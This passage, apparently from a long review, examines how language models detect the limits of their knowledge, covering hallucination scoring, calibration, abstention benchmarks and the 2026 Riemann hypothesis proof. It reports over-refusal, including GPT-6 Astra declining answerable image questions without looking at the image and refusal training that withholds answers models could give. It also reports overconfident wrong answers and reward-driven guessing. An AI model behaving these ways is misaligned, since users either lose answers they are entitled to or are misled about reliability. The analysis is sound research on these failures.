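The expected score for answering is positive only when $p > t$, meaning the model's chance of being correct exceeds the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$, and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. AA-Omniscience's index already uses the 1-point penalty, but its instructions do not tell the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated because, if it is hidden, its size will affect how a model that often abstains ranks against one that rarely does.

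They also want penalties in the main rankings, not only in specialist hallucination tests. Artificial Analysis has moved that way with its overall index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% and the share of missed questions on which the model gave no wrong answer counts for 5%. Under these weights, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 30% gains from one more guess only if that guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct.

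However, a penalty for wrong answers does not force a model to be cautious. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the AA-Omniscience index with a hallucination rate of 88%, because its lead in correct answers outweighed its errors (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The scoring rule also helps only a model whose confidence at least partly predicts whether it is correct.

### Signs of ignorance in the answers

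One way to estimate confidence without access to a model's internals is to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. A second program groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Then $H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays give 1.10, the highest value possible for three answers, and so correctly expose a guess.

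Ten identical answers have zero entropy, even if all ten are wrong. This can happen when the training text repeats a common misconception, and sampling more answers will not reveal the mistake. High entropy is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the fact or may recall it unreliably when the question is worded this way.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence. The model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Small open models can be far worse calibrated. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them for a confidence figure with each answer. Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best overall score, was correct on 50% of the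 questions it answered, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 48 percentage points on average. If all of that gap was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 98%.

Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate and judge its answers by their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording indicates how reliable an answer is. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that didn't name the person or thing it was about. For example, the question of which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief". Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

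The complete questions are more relevant here, since the others fail because of what the user left out. The models answered 98% of the complete questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong. They hedged 22% of the wrong answers and 8% of the correct ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but the lack of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

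The format of a prompt also changes how often a model abstains from answering. *Know2Guess* mixes answerable questions with invented ones that have no answer. Two of its prompts require the same four lines of output (a decision, a confidence figure, an answer and a reason code), but the shorter one opens with an instruction to answer or explicitly abstain. Switching from the standard prompt to the shorter one raised Llama-3-8B's abstention rate on the invented questions from 11% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones from 41% to 37%. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so a knowledge boundary based on abstentions partly reflects the instructions.

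Researchers can also automate the search for a model's knowledge boundary. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) train a program to write questions for a model and reward the program when the uncertainty in the model's word choices changes sharply between answers.

### Supplying the fact or admitting the gap

Retrieval gives the model documents to read, usually from a search engine. Searching for every question is slow and costly, so some systems search only when the model seems unsure. Their success depends on how many of its knowledge gaps the model detects. In Jackson and colleagues' results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 of every 100 questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, meaning that about 22 of its 84 misses were wrong answers and the other 62 were abstentions or partly correct answers. If every abstention triggered a perfect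 search, the system could repair at most 62 of Haiku's misses, but at most 12 of GPT-5's 61. Haiku could therefore answer more questions correctly than GPT-5 when both use search, despite knowing far less.

Hedging would be a poor trigger for a search. On Sadi and colleagues' complete questions, a system that searched only when the model hedged would have missed more than three quarters of the errors. Even a search made at the right time can return a misleading page.

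Parameter editing changes the few parameters that seem to store a particular fact, for example after a company appoints a new chief executive. It suits a small number of known corrections. But a fact may have no single location in the parameters, and models may store the link from company to executive separately from the link from executive to company. An edited model may correctly name the company's new chief executive but fail to name the company that person runs, so anyone who edits a model needs to test reworded and reversed questions too.

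Fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples, can add many facts at once, but it can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination and later raised it. Hallucination probably rose because each new example showed the model giving a confident answer that its parameters did not yet support. Fine-tuning may also weaken recall of older facts, as the fall in TriviaQA scores after specialist training showed.

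Developers can instead train a model to say "I don't know". A common method is to sample several answers to each training question, mark the question as unknown if too many are wrong, and train the model to decline it. With a strict cut-off, such as Cheng and colleagues' rule that all ten answers must be right, a model would learn to decline questions that it answers correctly nine times out of ten. This method also labels recall failures as missing facts, so it may teach a model to withhold facts that it could have recalled with a better prompt or some thinking.

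Benchmarks have trouble measuring over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. But Argon's net score on AA-Omniscience was no higher than 46, the third-best result. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, compared with about 59% for Carbon. Argon may know less than Carbon, or it may over-refuse more often, and the published scores fit both explanations.

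*Know2Guess* has the opposite problem. Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the answerable questions, and Meng and colleagues count all of these abstentions as unnecessary. But declining is correct when the model lacks the answer, even if the question is answerable in general. Of the 867 answerable questions, Qwen3-8B got 297 right and 258 wrong and declined 312. Qwen3.5-9B got 419 right and 399 wrong and declined 49. If each error cancels one correct answer, as in AA-Omniscience, Qwen3-8B scores higher on these questions despite declining more, by 39 points to 20. To find out how many of its 312 abstentions were unnecessary, researchers would have to make Qwen3-8B answer those questions in several wordings and count how many it got right.

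## Questions to which nobody has the answer

Model-agnostic unknown knowledge is what humans do not know, so a model cannot look it up and should say that no answer exists. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists the Known-Unknown Questions dataset for this class, which Amayuelas and colleagues built for their 2023 paper. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without a definite answer and explained why nobody can answer them, and three workers voted on each question's category. The researchers matched these with 3,447 similar answerable questions from existing tests. The last column of the table is not part of the dataset.

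| Category | Questions | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 659 (19.2%) | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | Waiting |
| Unsolved problem | 437 (12.7%) | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | A discovery |
| Controversial | 676 (19.7%) | How do you describe happiness? | Nothing, since answers differ from person to person |
| False assumption | 520 (15.1%) | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? | Correcting the question |
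| Counterfactual | 568 (16.5%) | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | No direct test |
| Ambiguous | 577 (16.8%) | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | A detail from the user |

Only the first two categories, 32% of the questions, clearly consist of things that humans do not know. People know that Detroit was not chosen for the next Olympics, and a model that has learned this can correct the question. Disagreements about happiness don't come from a missing fact. Some counterfactuals have known answers, such as what would have happened to a glass dropped on concrete, but nobody can rerun a war to see how else it might have gone. The watermelon question can't be answered because it doesn't specify which watermelon.

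The survey is inconsistent about ambiguity. It describes arbitrary replies to ambiguous questions as a failure on model-agnostic unknown knowledge. But its discussion of uncertainty links ambiguous prompts to the gap between the outward and parametric boundaries, where prompt-sensitive known knowledge lies. The same question would then concern both something nobody knows and something the model knows.

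The conflict arises because the four classes are for pieces of knowledge, and an ambiguous question does not correspond to a single piece. If there were two Harrow Bridges and a model knew when each had opened, "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" would still have no single right answer. Nothing is unknown in that case, so the survey's second placement fits better. Neither placement fits a question about the weight of a watermelon that nobody has weighed.

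### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, so more knowledge would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as with the roll of a fair die. The survey counts ambiguity as aleatoric because a model could not learn from any amount of training which of several meanings a particular user intends.

One way to separate the two is to clarify the question in several ways and see whether the answers settle down. If $A$ is the model's answer and $C$ the clarification, the total entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

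$$H(A) = I(A; C) + H(A \mid C)$$

The term $I(A; C)$ is the uncertainty that disappears once the user picks a meaning, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains.

Suppose "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" has three equally likely meanings: the average supermarket watermelon, the heaviest on record, or the one on the user's kitchen table. A model gives one consistent answer for the average and another for the record, but spreads its guesses for the one on the table evenly over four other weights. The total entropy of its answers is 1.56 nats. Clarifying which watermelon the user means removes 1.10 nats and leaves 0.46, all from the one on the table. Further rewording will not reduce this remaining uncertainty, because the user needs to weigh the watermelon.

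This method identifies ambiguity, but it does not separate facts that one model lacks from facts that nobody has. A model asked to name the next decade's best stock would give scattered answers after any clarification, and so would a model asked for an obscure date it never learned. The uncertainty about the fair die also remains after clarification, although it is aleatoric. The survey finds the same weakness in methods that teach models to refuse. Because these methods do not distinguish the two kinds of unknowns, models also refuse questions that have answers.

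### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including parts of Known-Unknown Questions. Some questions have unknown or subjective answers, or contain false premises. Others are about facts that may have changed since the model's training, or leave out necessary background or the user's intention. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give their dog, which was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model can pass by declining to answer, asking for the weight or explaining what is missing.

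The models did best on questions with unknown answers, and some scored almost perfectly on one small set of them. On a set of medical questions with missing details, some scored close to zero. Models therefore handle famous mysteries fairly well but fail more often when an ordinary-looking question leaves out necessary information. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones.

On this benchmark, training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average when they should have. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. When the researchers let s1.1 think for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell. They suspect that rewarding correct answers biases models towards giving a definite answer.

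The finding still held for small open models in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruction-only versions were better at abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their thinking but kept going. A reward that penalised thinking beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the thinking by 44%. Reasoning itself is therefore probably not what weakens abstention, and much depends on what the training rewards.

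Results for a wider range of models are mixed. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models with thinking on and off. When the models had retrieved documents to read, thinking raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 percentage points for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven. Without documents, thinking changed 372 abstentions into claims that the question's premise was false, and 51 such claims into abstentions. So some of the apparent loss of caution may be a change in how models object to a question. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased.

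Some of the newest large models reliably decline to answer when evidence is missing. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions that could not be answered from the available satellite data, each asked three times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each declined in 35 of these 36 runs, and in fewer than 5% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36, but also in 38.8% of runs on the answerable recognition questions, usually without having looked at an image.

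*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports less favourable results. When its researchers replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with a wrong one, eight recent models abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average. With the right option present, their abstention rates had ranged from 0% to 63%. How often these models abstained depended much more on a general tendency to decline than on whether the right answer was there. Both studies show that the leading models differ greatly from one another, but neither compares a model before and after reasoning training, so they cannot show whether the 24% drop still applies to leading models.

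Abstention scores also depend on what a benchmark counts as unanswerable. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that AbstentionBench has no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. They trained small models to say "I don't know" to maths problems the models were unlikely to solve. AbstentionBench counts that response as a mistake if the problem is solvable, and *Know2Guess* does much the same.

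### Signs that a model has noticed the flaw

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that models recognise an unsolvable problem even when they go on to answer it. They gave five open reasoning models maths problems that lacked key information or had some other flaw, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. On the main test set, the models gave that reply only 17–54% of the time. Otherwise they either invented the missing details or kept reasoning without making progress until they reached the length limit.

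The researchers then interrupted the models at several points in their thinking and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been going in circles, it correctly declined to answer at one of these points. Probes trained on the models' internal activity also distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the thinking. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it.

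Some of this evidence has other explanations. Interrupting a model several times gives it several chances to say "I don't know". The probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, so they may partly detect signs of editing. The models gave many correct explanations when asked why a problem was unanswerable, but that question reveals that the problem has a flaw.

Their remedy provides stronger evidence that the signal is useful. It monitors the model's internal activity and encourages the model to abstain when the problem appears unsolvable. Abstention rose to 61–78% on the main test set, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

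### Refusing or asking

A refusal is unhelpful if one more detail would have let the model answer. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Jingyu Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that "I don't know" is the right response to questions nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050. For other questions, a model should work out why it is unsure. It can then search for a missing document, reason for longer about a hard problem, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

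They tested six models on 650 cases, each with one of these three causes. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the right cause 55% of the time. Always choosing ambiguity would have scored 38%, and Llama-3-70B scored only 41%. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous cases, but 61% of the cases it labelled ambiguous had another cause. For example, if a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the model has a document about classes in London, it may ask whether the user means London. Models also rarely attributed their uncertainty to their own limited ability.

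The researchers suggest having the model write a follow-up question before it decides what to do. If the follow-up has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would fit, it should ask the user. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model has probably not understood the problem and should reason for longer.

Clarifying questions cost the user an extra turn, which the survey lists as a side effect. This cost is easy to overlook in the experiment, where GPT-4o played the user. Suppose the model's preferred interpretation is right with probability $r$, asking costs one turn, and a wrong interpretation costs the equivalent of $w$ turns. Asking is worthwhile when

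$$(1 - r)\,w > 1$$

If the model's interpretation is right 80% of the time, it should ask a question only when a mistake would be worse than losing five turns. The user can correct a mistake about the watermelon in one turn, so the model should give a typical weight and state its assumption. A mistake about the dog's medicine could be dangerous, so the model should ask.

### The Riemann hypothesis

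Some questions stop being unanswerable. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. This would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

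On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent programs had checked it, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It also passed every check reported in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

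The universal knowledge boundary changes over time, so any description of it needs a date. "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" lay outside it at the start of November 2026 and inside it by the end of the month. The reasons for the answer are taking longer to become common knowledge. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still relies on 13 statements that it does not fully prove.

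The case also shows that an answer can be checkable before anyone knows it. In mathematics, for example, a computer can verify a proposed proof even if nobody knew beforehand whether the statement was true. The survey's formula for this class does not allow for such answers.

Benchmark questions whose correct answer is "unknown" can expire when the answer becomes known. If a test from 2023 asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and expects abstention, it will mark a correct answer as wrong once the hypothesis is proved or disproved. All 437 unsolved problems in Known-Unknown Questions carry this risk. Questions about the future expire only if they refer to a fixed date, such as the weather in 2050. A question about the best stock "in 10 years" doesn't expire, because the date moves forward each time the question is asked. Test designers need to record when each answer was last confirmed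 to be unknown and check again before reusing the question.

A model trained before November 2026 could once correctly say that nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Now it needs to search for the answer, or at least say that its information may be out of date.

The survey generally assumes that models know nothing beyond human knowledge, but it allows for outliers. Claude's part in the proof is not necessarily one, because a long search can find an answer that was never stored in the model's parameters. A program that generated every possible Lean proof in order of length and checked each one would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, although it would contain no number theory and would take impossibly long. Claude's search was far better guided, both by what Claude had learned and by Alpöge's ideas. Its success shows that Claude could help construct a proof, but not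 that any single prompt could have drawn the proof from its parameters.

A correct answer before the proof would not have shown knowledge either. A model might have given "true" a probability of 0.9 on every wording of the question, perhaps because its training text often described the hypothesis as probably true. Under the survey's definitions, the matter would be model-agnostic unknown knowledge before the proof. Afterwards, the same model would meet the condition for prompt-agnostic known knowledge, even though its parameters had not changed. Asking the model for a proof would have distinguished knowledge from a merely correct answer, but the formulas use only the probability of the answer.
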